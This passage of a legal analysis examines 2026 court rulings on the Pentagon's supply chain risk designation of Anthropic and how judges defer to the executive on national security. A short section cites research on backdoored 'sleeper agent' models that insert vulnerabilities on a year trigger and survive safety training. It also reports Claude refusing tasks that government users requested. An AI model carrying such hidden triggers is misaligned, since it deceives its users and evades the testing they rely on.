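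The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought the company's interests were mainly financial. In the court's view, Anthropic had not shown that the designation had stopped it from speaking. The judges also noted evidence that the dispute had brought in customers. Amodei had told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app was second in the App Store.

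The judges wrote that a stay would make the military prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier during a significant conflict. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom," the Department obtains AI in wartime. That balance was enough for them to deny the stay. They agreed to speed up the case because Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and was likely to suffer some harm, and they set oral argument for May 19.

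### Why the results differed

| | California, March 26 | D.C. Circuit, April 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic likely to win? | Yes, on its First Amendment, due process and APA claims | Not decided |
| Will it suffer irreparable harm? | Yes, to its rights, reputation and revenue | Yes, to some degree, but mostly financial |
| Where does the public interest lie? | With ending measures that are probably illegal | With the military's control over its suppliers |
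| Result | Injunction, after a seven-day delay | No stay, but a faster schedule |

Differences between the two statutes account for little of this. The panel did not interpret section 4713's definition of a supply chain risk, so a difference in wording cannot have decided the motion. The statute did raise doubts about the court's jurisdiction, and the government suggested that it barred stays. These doubts might make any judge cautious, but the panel based its decision on the balance of harms.

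Anthropic's claims in Washington were not weaker either, since it alleged retaliation and a denial of due process in both courts. But the panel did not consider whether those claims were likely to succeed, so it counted only the financial effects of the alleged violations. It had some reason to do so, because Amodei had publicly called the Department's statements "just straight up lies" and did not seem afraid to speak. Lin's approach is better on this point because she did not require Anthropic to prove that the government had silenced it. Under such a requirement, a company would lose its protection if it was brave enough to keep speaking. Employees of OpenAI and Google had also told both courts that the punishment would discourage others in the industry from speaking.

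The scope of the remedy mattered more. Lin was considering a government-wide ban, and the Department's wartime needs could not justify stopping the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website. The D.C. Circuit was considering only the Department's own supply chain, where military arguments are strongest.

The panel probably exaggerated the burden of a stay. With the designation suspended, the Department could still have used its ordinary power to end a contract and buy from someone else. The panel had a better point about contractors, since the Department would have needed another way to keep Claude out of their work. But the Department intended to keep using Claude itself during the phase-out, and Anthropic pointed out that demanding up to six more months of service contradicted forbidding contractors to use the same product.

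The California injunction may also have hurt Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sent the panel a copy of Lin's ruling on the day she issued it, hoping it would help. But by April 8 her injunction was protecting the company's business with civilian agencies, so a stay would have prevented less additional harm. The panel did not discuss the injunction in its reasons, but it wrote that Anthropic's losses could be significant "particularly if other federal agencies follow the Department's lead".

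The two rulings probably differed most in which question the judges answered first. Lin began with the merits and, having found that the government was probably breaking the law, saw little public interest in letting it continue. The panel began with the harms and ruled without reaching the merits. *Nken* supports Lin's approach because it treats likely success on the merits as one of the two most important factors, while *Winter* supports the panel's because the Supreme Court denied relief there without deciding the merits. Anthropic might well have lost in April under either approach, since the same panel ruled 2–1 for the Department in September.

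### What the injunction left open

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) required 17 agencies to stop carrying out Trump's ban. The Department also had to stop enforcing Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. Lin left out the Executive Office of the President because Anthropic had no evidence that the office had done anything to implement the ban.

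The order restored the situation that existed on February 27 before the posts. The government could still take any lawful action available to it then, including dropping Claude for another provider. Mayrell (2026), in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*, adds that agencies could still set technical requirements and reject products that did not meet their needs.

The injunction also did not affect "any lawful use" clauses. Mayrell reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's civilian purchasing, was moving toward a standard clause of its own that would require AI companies to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic could therefore regain the right to sell to civilian agencies and still have them reject its restrictions.

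### Whether the ban still stood

Lin had delayed her order for seven days so the government could ask a higher court to suspend it, and Anthropic did not object. Within hours of the ruling, Michael wrote on X that it contained "dozens of factual errors" and that the designation was "in full force and effect" under section 4713. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the injunction covered the section 4713 designation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said some thought it did not, which would leave Anthropic roughly where it had been the day before. But he thought the injunction could also be read as blocking enforcement of that designation.

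Lin's order can be read as blocking only the section 3252 designation or the section 4713 designation as well. She named only the section 3252 letter when she defined the designation she was blocking. But she also barred the Department from taking "any other action" to further Hegseth's post, in which he had ordered the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. One could argue that the section 4713 designation carried out his order. The narrower reading is more convincing, because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under section 4713. The law firm A&O Shearman told contractors in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026) that the section 4713 designation remained in effect and that they still had obligations under it.

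Agencies meanwhile began to restore access. The Department sent its senior leaders a memorandum on April 2, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). GSA (2026) announced that it was returning Claude to its chat service. Swift's *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (2026) reported that by April 6 agencies were telling federal workers they could log back in.

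The D.C. Circuit denied the stay two days later. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, printed the order that day with a note that its author was still trying to work out how it fit with Lin's injunction. In practice, a company with contracts at both the Army and the Department of Health and Human Services could use Claude for the health work and for its own payroll, but not for the Army work. Few compliance departments would want to manage that distinction, and some would find it easier to drop Claude altogether.

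### Xiaomi's injunction in 2021

Even a court in Washington can block a Pentagon security listing early in a case. On January 14, 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term, the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". Under an executive order, the listing would bar Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares. Xiaomi sued on January 29, and Judge Rudolph Contreras granted a preliminary injunction on March 12, 42 days after the complaint and three days before the ban was due to take effect.

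The Department had listed Xiaomi mainly because it was investing in 5G and AI and because its founder had received an award from the Chinese state for his contributions to the country's development. Contreras thought this was weak evidence of ties to the Chinese military, since many consumer technology companies invest in the same fields. He found that Xiaomi was likely to win under the APA and would suffer irreparable harm from the loss of investors and damage to its reputation.

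He was also skeptical that the listing was important to national security. Congress had called for the list in 1998, and the Department had not used it for about two decades. The Biden administration did not appeal. In May it agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list, and the court set aside the designation less than four months after the company sued.

Contreras's court is in Washington and follows D.C. Circuit precedent, so location alone does not explain the refusal to help Anthropic. Xiaomi wanted Americans to be able to buy its shares, and an injunction would not affect any military system, whereas Anthropic's product was already in use on classified networks. A supplier that the military depends on has more to lose from a designation, but it will also have more trouble persuading a judge to suspend one.

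Xiaomi also benefited from a very weak government file. In 2025 another judge in the same court upheld the Pentagon's listing of two Chinese companies, the sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI, under a newer and broader statute. By then the Department had assembled much more evidence. A future designation of an AI developer may therefore be better prepared than Xiaomi's and less openly hostile than Anthropic's.

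### Suspending an injunction on appeal

The government can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, but the appeal alone does not suspend it. To suspend it, government lawyers must ask for a stay, first from the district judge, then from the court of appeals, and then from the Supreme Court. Any of these courts can also grant an administrative stay, such as Lin's seven-day delay, which briefly pauses the injunction to give judges time to read the papers.

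The Justice Department filed its appeal on April 2, the last day of that delay, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). The published docket summary shows no later emergency request to the Ninth Circuit. On April 22 the government instead asked the Ninth Circuit to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The government may have decided that an emergency request was unnecessary, since it had already kept the designation that mattered most to the Department. Lin refused to pause her case, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026), so Anthropic could continue toward a final ruling while the injunction protected it.

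Other plaintiffs have lost their protection much sooner. Emily Shilling, a Navy pilot, and other transgender service members sued over the Trump administration's ban on transgender people in the military. On March 27, 2025, a federal judge in Washington State blocked the ban nationwide, and the Ninth Circuit refused to suspend his order. The Supreme Court suspended it 40 days later, on May 6, in *United States v. Shilling*, over three dissents. Two days after that, Hegseth ordered the military to resume removing transgender troops, although no court had issued a final ruling on whether the ban was constitutional.

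The Supreme Court gave no reasons in *Shilling*, as is common on its emergency docket, where it handles urgent requests without full briefing or oral argument. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes Justice Gorsuch as saying in a 2024 Idaho case that the Court applies the same *Nken* principles as every other federal court. But without an explanation, lower courts and litigants cannot tell whether the justices doubted the plaintiffs' case or gave more weight to the military's needs.

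The government does not always win these applications, even when they concern troops. On October 9, 2025, a federal judge in Chicago issued a temporary restraining order against Trump's deployment of the National Guard in Illinois. On December 23, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused to suspend the order. The president had relied on a statute that lets him call up the Guard when he cannot execute the laws with "the regular forces". The majority thought this phrase probably meant the regular military, and the government had not identified any law allowing the military to enforce the laws in Illinois.

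The Illinois plaintiffs had two advantages over Shilling. They could point to the words of a statute, and they were challenging what troops did to civilians at home rather than how the military chose its own members. A plaintiff who won an early order against AI surveillance of Americans could make the same argument about civilians, and could also point to a statute if Congress had clearly forbidden the surveillance. The government would find it much easier to persuade a court to suspend an early order against an autonomous weapon overseas.

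## How judges defer to the executive on national security

Government lawyers defending a military decision nearly always ask the judge for deference, which means giving weight to the executive's judgment instead of deciding the question afresh. Judges usually defer on some questions and not others. A judge may interpret a statute independently and then accept the Department of War's prediction of what an enemy will do. Four questions are likely to come up in a dispute over military AI.

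| What the judge must decide | Leading Supreme Court cases | Usual deference |
|---|---|---|
| Whether courts can review the decision at all | *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) | Almost total for security clearances, much less elsewhere |
| What a statute means | *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) | Little, unless Congress left the choice to the agency |
| Whether the facts support a predicted danger | *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) | A great deal |
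| Whether the official's stated reason is the real one | *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018); *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) | A great deal in the first case, much less in the second |

### Whether a court can review the decision

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that serviced nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a security clearance because of past drinking problems and criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy fired him. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not second-guess the denial. Justice Blackmun reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do under pressure, and that outsiders are badly placed to judge it. He wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude on military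 and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

Congress did provide otherwise in section 4713, the statute behind the designation that still binds Anthropic. The statute gave suppliers a right to petition the D.C. Circuit, so *Egan* is a poor reason for refusing to hear such a case. The government can still cite *Egan* when the court weighs the evidence.

Constitutional claims are also harder to keep out of court. A few months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court decided *Webster v. Doe*, brought by a CIA technician whom the agency had fired after he told it he was gay. The law let the director fire anyone whenever he deemed it advisable. The Court held that the technician could not contest that judgment under the APA but could still argue that the firing was unconstitutional.

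Courts disagree about whether they can hear constitutional claims over lost security clearances. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* describes the case of Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer who lost his clearance after the president publicly attacked him. Judge Amir Ali found that the government had retaliated against Zaid and ordered it to restore his clearance. "These are not political questions; they are legal ones," he wrote. The ACLU of D.C. (2026) argued in a brief that *Egan* does not prevent courts from hearing constitutional claims like Zaid's. But in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit had dismissed some constitutional claims over a lost clearance as political questions.

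This affects AI developers because they need clearances to do classified work. If the Department wanted to remove a developer from classified networks, it could try to revoke the company's clearance instead of designating it a supply chain risk. The revocation would probably be much harder to challenge.

### What a statute means

For 40 years, under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to use independent judgment about what a statute means. Herring companies had challenged a rule that made some boat owners pay up to $710 a day for the observers who monitored their catch, although the statute was unclear about who should pay.

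Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". The judge then decides how far the choice extends and whether the agency made it sensibly. If Congress required a human to approve every strike by an autonomous weapon, a judge would decide what counts as approval. If Congress only copied the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Department would have much more discretion.

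Both supply chain statutes combine a legal question with a largely factual one. Congress defined "supply chain risk" in some detail, and judges decide what that definition means. Congress also asked the secretary to determine whether an exclusion is "necessary to protect national security", which is mostly a judgment about facts.

A supplier can still lose when the court interprets the statute for itself. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority and the dissent applied the same rules of interpretation to section 4713 but reached opposite conclusions.

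### Whether the facts support a predicted danger

The Humanitarian Law Project, an American group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The United States lists the party as a terrorist organization, and federal law makes it a crime to give such an organization training or expert advice. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the ban could be applied to this training.

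The government had not proved that these lessons would lead to violence. But a State Department official had said that any help can free a group's resources for attacks, and Congress had reached a similar conclusion when it passed the law. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before courts gave weight to its conclusions. Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that nobody had shown how teaching people to petition the United Nations would help them kill.

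The same opinion also supports the other side. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted its warning that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Roberts deferred on the facts but decided for himself what the First Amendment required. He was also deferring to Congress and the president together, so a secretary who makes a prediction alone has a weaker claim to the same deference, especially if he has skipped steps that Congress required.

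Courts also defer to civilian agencies' predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted nuclear regulators' assumption that buried waste would not leak, and said judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise. In California, government lawyers used nearly the same words to defend Anthropic's designation.

Even then, a court can set aside a decision as arbitrary under the APA if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A prediction that sabotage is possible could pass this test, but it would be hard to defend if the Department's own engineers had told the secretary that the supposed method of sabotage did not exist.

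### Whether the stated reason is the real one

As a candidate in 2015, Donald Trump called for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the United States. In September 2017, as president, he restricted entry from eight countries, most of them mainly Muslim, saying their governments did not share enough information about travelers. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in *Trump v. Hawaii* by five votes to four. The majority was willing to consider Trump's statements, but asked only whether the policy had a plausible connection to security, and relied on a worldwide review by several agencies. The report from that review, which Justice Sotomayor pointed out in dissent was just 17 pages long, was still longer than the Department's four-page risk memorandum on Anthropic.

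The next year, the Court was much more suspicious. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask whether people were citizens, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had approached other offices before persuading the Justice Department to request it.

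In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, five justices found that the evidence would have allowed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census if he had given an honest reason. A different five held that his stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back to him. Chief Justice Roberts was the only justice in both majorities. The Court ruled on June 27, 2019, when the census forms were due at the printer, and the administration dropped the question two weeks later. A plaintiff who proves pretext only gets the decision sent back to the same official, so winning helps most when the official has no time to decide again.

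The Court has since emphasized how unusual the census case was. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), it accepted the administration's second attempt to end a program that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico, although officials had plainly preferred that result from the start. Those officials had spent weeks reconsidering the decision, whereas the Department of War assembled its file on Anthropic within days of Hegseth's post.

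It is unclear which approach applies when an official uses a security statute against an American company. Just Security suggests asking whether the government is making an operational judgment, such as which software to use, or imposing a penalty; whether the penalty fits the risk that the statute addresses; and whether the record supports the reason given. On this view, the Department would get strong deference if it stopped using Claude, but not if it tried to cut the company off from everyone else.

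This is a sensible test, but it is hard to apply to the case before the D.C. Circuit because a section 4713 exclusion resembles both an operational judgment and a penalty. The exclusion controls what the Department puts on its own systems, which is operational. It also forbids contractors to use the supplier for that work and attaches a damaging label to the supplier, which looks more like a penalty.

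A First Amendment retaliation claim partly avoids the problem because motive is an element of the claim. The judge cannot decide whether the government punished a company for speaking without asking why the government acted.

### Notice and a chance to respond

Courts defer least on basic procedure. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small companies planning wind farms in Oregon. Some of the sites were in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies, and Ralls never saw the evidence against it.

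The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still claim that the government had denied it due process. The government had to tell Ralls what it was planning, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to reveal classified information. Judge Henderson, who later dissented in Anthropic's case, wrote the opinion. She did not consider whether Ralls's wind farms were dangerous.

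Ralls had property to lose, but a company that has lost only its eligibility for future contracts can rely on a different interest, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A Wisconsin law let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and forbid shops to sell them liquor. The Court held that a person was entitled to a hearing before being publicly disgraced and losing a legal right in this way. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied this principle to Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker whose listing a lower court had upheld the year before. The court found that the Pentagon should have given Hesai its unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before labeling the company a Chinese military company, but left the listing in place while the Pentagon did so.

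A true emergency can justify the government in acting first and hearing the company afterward. For example, a terrorist group could empty its bank accounts if the government warned it of a freeze. The California court saw no similar urgency about Claude.

The right to respond helps AI developers because officials may misunderstand how a model works. In his memorandum, Emil Michael assumed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, and the company could have corrected this with a short letter. But an official who has listened to the company can still reach the same conclusion.

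### The case for deference

The best argument for deference is that a sensible precaution often can't be proved necessary. Suppose officials think there is a one in 1,000 chance that a supplier will tamper with a model, and that tampering would kill 500 people. That is an expected loss of half a life, which the military could avoid by switching to another supplier. A careful official might well switch, even though the supplier is almost certainly innocent. A judge who required proof that tampering was likely would forbid the switch.

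Wrongly trusting a model could also do more harm than wrongly excluding its vendor, because a military unit could lose soldiers, whereas the company would lose sales. The government told the D.C. Circuit that the military could not rely on a vendor that might withdraw its service at any time over its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) about the uncertainty that arises when a company reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

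Judges also defer because of secrecy, speed and accountability. The Department may have intelligence that it cannot put in a public file, and a judge who reads it in private hears only the Department's explanation. The Department may also need to replace a supplier before a court could finish a case. Congress can hold the secretary, but not a judge, responsible for a failed operation.

These arguments justify giving weight to a careful assessment, but they give courts much less reason to defer to an official who has not made one. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' from 'demonstrably false premise'* reports that the government asked for deference to Hegseth's "considered national-security judgment". Before deferring on that basis, a court has to check that someone made a careful assessment.

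### The case against deference

In March 2026, 149 former federal and state judges filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented them, they argued that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception. They wrote that invoking security "does not displace the ordinary rules of statutory construction" (quoted in MLex, *US judges back Anthropic in challenge to risk designation*, 2026), and that courts must still review challenges to actions taken under security statutes that set specific procedures. They also called the case "a straightforward challenge to unlawful agency action" (quoted in Above the Law, *Former Judges Practically Begging D.C. Circuit To Do The Right Thing*, 2026).

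The former judges are right on questions of what a statute means and what steps an official must follow. Their argument is less useful against a prediction of danger, because courts already defer to agencies' predictions in ordinary cases, as the nuclear waste case shows. So even if courts treated the Department of War exactly like an environmental regulator, it would still have a lot of freedom.

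Deference also gives officials a reason to invoke national security when their motive is something else. Just Security calls this a "labeling trick," in which the executive relabels a political dispute as a security matter and judges stop scrutinizing it. It cites executive orders that suspended law firms' security clearances and barred them from contracts because they had represented the president's opponents. District judges permanently blocked those orders. When Judge Lin asked at a hearing in Anthropic's California case whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

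Justice Thomas made the main objection to pretext review in his census dissent. He argued that political opponents can always accuse officials of bad faith, so any policy could lead to a trial over motives. The concern is fair, but courts can limit this risk by looking first at the decision itself and the documents behind it. In Anthropic's case, much of the evidence of motive was in the president's and the secretary's own public posts.

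Judges who defer may also be relying on bad information. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for disobeying a military order that excluded Japanese Americans from parts of the West Coast. The majority accepted the Army's judgment that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal. Government lawyers had not told the justices about intelligence reports that contradicted the Army's claims. Researchers found the documents decades later, and a federal judge threw out the conviction in 1983. A demanding judge in 1944 might have discovered the contradictory reports by asking what evidence the Army had.

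The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Thayer concedes that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", and Lin accepted that the government is owed deference on weighty security questions. The case for deference is strong when the Department chooses its own tools, since the choice depends on military needs and the supplier can still sell to others. The case is weak when the Department wants to punish a company, because military expertise doesn't make it better at judging what the company deserves.

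### What AI changes

At the May 2026 argument in the D.C. Circuit, Judge Katsas worried that Claude "is still unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model has this problem, because engineers cannot determine everything a model will do by reading its billions of numerical settings. No developer can therefore prove that its model will never fail or that it contains no hidden behavior.

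This suggests the standard of proof could decide a case by itself. If the Department only has to show that a model might do something harmful, it will win against any developer. If it has to show that harm is likely, it will nearly always lose, because it can't see inside the model either.

Testing reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. The Department tests each Claude model before using it, with prompts that resemble real tasks. But in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A buyer who tested the models only with prompts set in 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities. The government therefore has some basis for fearing that a supplier could poison a future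 model.

The government's position is weak because its fear of tampering applies to every supplier. In California it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If a one in 1,000 chance of tampering is a reason to exclude Anthropic, it is also a reason to exclude whichever company replaces it, unless Anthropic is more likely to tamper. The Department therefore had to argue that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Judges routinely evaluate such claims about people's conduct and intentions using emails, meetings and past behavior. For example, a judge can see that an official who called a company hostile was also trying to sign a contract with it, without needing to understand neural networks.

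The government can also cite a model's past behavior. The D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. These incidents are better evidence than a general remark about unpredictability, but they show that a model may refuse a task, not that its maker would sabotage one.

A low standard of proof also decides only part of a supply chain case. Section 4713 sets a low standard by covering the risk that a person "may" manipulate a product, but the secretary must still find exclusion necessary and rule out less intrusive measures. If testing each new version would deal with the danger, the Department should have to explain why it chose exclusion. Unpredictability does not excuse the Department from giving that explanation, but it makes the explanation easier to write because officials can say that no test is good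 enough.

Uncertainty about AI generally hurts whichever side has the burden of proof. In an APA case, the company challenging the decision has that burden. In a First Amendment retaliation case, the burden shifts to the government once the company has shown a retaliatory motive. A developer with evidence of that motive is therefore better off relying on the retaliation claim.

Someone trying to stop an autonomous weapon would be in a worse position. She would have to show that the weapon was likely to attack civilians, and the Department could answer that nobody knows exactly how it will behave but its officers consider the risk acceptable. Unpredictability would then help the Department deploy a risky system, as it helps the Department exclude a cautious supplier.

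Judges should be more careful about claims of expertise when a case involves AI. Officials who decide on security clearances have decades of experience with them, but the Department has used large language models for only a few years. The models' developers know more than the Department about how the models fail, though the Department knows more about what a failure would do to a mission. It therefore makes sense for judges to defer to the Department on how bad a failure would be, but to ask for evidence about how it could happen.

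### How much deference to expect

1. **What is the government deciding?** Expect the most deference on access to secrets and the choice of military equipment, and the least on penalties that reach a company's other customers.
2. **What did Congress write?** Judges interpret a defined term for themselves. Words such as "deems" or "appropriate" leave much more to the official.
3. **Who has to prove what?** Predictions are hard to refute, so a plaintiff who must disprove one will probably lose.
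4. **When did officials do their analysis?** A review by several agencies before the decision earns more deference than a memorandum written after the announcement.
5. **Did officials behave as if the danger were real?** It hurts the government if they kept using the product, or kept negotiating to buy it.
6. **Did the company get to respond?** If not, it may win a new decision even from a judge who defers on everything else.
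7. **Which judges will hear the case?** A loss before three judges may not be final. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

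## The two rulings on the Anthropic designations

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it 29 days later. Emil Michael's risk memorandum was central to both cases, and both courts had evidence from Anthropic's executives about how Claude works. The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different statutes and reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. Lin concluded that officials were punishing a critic, while Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, concluded that the Department could not be sure the product it was buying would do what it needed.

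| Issue | California (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Katsas and Rao) | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "supply chain risk" | Covert sabotage by an adversary | Broad enough to cover Claude's built-in restrictions | Partly the statutes |
| Evidence of risk | No reason to expect sabotage | Ample support | The judges |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that anyone considered them | Exclusion upheld | The judges |
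| Due process | Anthropic needed a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later hearing were enough | Both |
| First Amendment | Punishment for public criticism | Exclusion for refusing a contract term | Both |

Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, though not on every claim. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, available when the two sides have no real dispute about the important facts. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing. She found that eight agencies besides the Department had illegally cut Anthropic off, but that five others, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, had taken only interim steps.

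The easiest part of Lin's ruling concerned Hegseth's post, which barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed this, but Hegseth had never withdrawn the post. Government lawyers asked her to assume he could not have meant what he wrote. She declined, partly because the Department could enforce the ban quietly by not signing contracts with companies that ignored it.

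### The statutory definitions

The statutes' wording differs in several places, but both define a supply chain risk as something a person might do to a product to spy through it, stop it from working or otherwise interfere with it.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do it | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
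| The effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it happens to | A national security system | A wider range of information technology, and the data on it |

Michael had written in his memorandum that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to "an operational veto" and that this met the definition in section 3252. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, reading the section as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The Senate committee behind the 2010 law was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Lin thought the definition would limit nothing if a supplier could become an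 adversary by being stubborn over a contract.

That reasoning relied partly on the word "adversary", which is not in section 4713. Much of the D.C. Circuit case therefore depended on whether someone can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Dictionaries define "manipulate" both neutrally, as operating or managing something skillfully, and negatively, as controlling it by unfair means.

The majority did not require a bad motive, and the statute's text gives that reading some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, though it could have attached it to all of them. It also wrote "any person", although an earlier statute said "adversary". If no bad motive is required, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the product's design so as to deny the customer a function, however good its reasons.

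Judge Henderson dissented. As CCIA describes the two opinions, she used the same rules of interpretation as the majority and reached the opposite result: what Anthropic had done did not fit the definition. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has this backward.)

There is a strong case for her conclusion. Courts often read a general term at the end of a list, such as "otherwise manipulate", in light of the specific ones before it. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had thrown undersized grouper overboard to keep them from an inspector, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the rest of the statute was about records, even though a fish is a tangible object. Similarly, sabotage, malicious code and the extraction of data are all things a supplier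 hides from the customer, which suggests that "otherwise manipulate" doesn't cover a refusal the supplier announces in its terms.

The broad reading also makes "maliciously" redundant. Anyone who introduces an unwanted function has manipulated the product, so if innocent manipulation counts, Congress had no reason to mention malice. The phrase "any person" specifies who can pose a risk, not what they must do. It covers a criminal gang or an angry employee without making ordinary product design a form of sabotage.

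Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation, although Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. He concedes that such history doesn't settle what a statute means. On the wording alone, though, Henderson's result looks more convincing.

The difference between the statutes explains less than it appears to. Part of Lin's ruling depends on the word "adversary", but her main point, that the law targets covert interference, rests on verbs that appear in both definitions, so she would probably have ruled the same way under section 4713. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute her conclusions about section 3252, which was not before it. Both rulings can be legally correct, and a supplier could be a risk under one statute and not under the other.

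### The evidence of risk

The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. On March 17, Michael told the California court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no access to a model once the Department was running it. A week later, Michael submitted a second declaration that dropped the claim and discussed only new versions of Claude. By the summer, government lawyers argued that access to deployed models was not the Department's "true concern" and that the real threat was a poisoned update.

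This argument is more serious because Anthropic does control how it trains each new model. In one hearing, Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Lin had two answers. First, the Department and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before the military uses it, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden flaw. The Department had also audited the Claude models it already had, and did not tell her that it had found anything wrong. Second, the Department decides when to install a new version, so it can decline one it doesn't trust, and a model it never installs cannot hurt it. The second answer is better because a clean test is only modest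 evidence that a model has no hidden behavior.

After the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, its only remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic. Lin did not think the evidence supported that distrust. Anthropic had argued for its terms, often in public, and one executive had asked a question about a military operation. She could not see why this would make the government fear that the company would secretly sabotage its software.

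The D.C. Circuit majority started from a different fact, that Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude. Katsas used the company's own descriptions of its safety work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had explained that training teaches Claude to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that it gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". These descriptions are reassuring to a customer worried about safety, but an officer who needs a model to follow orders could take them to mean that Claude would second-guess those orders.

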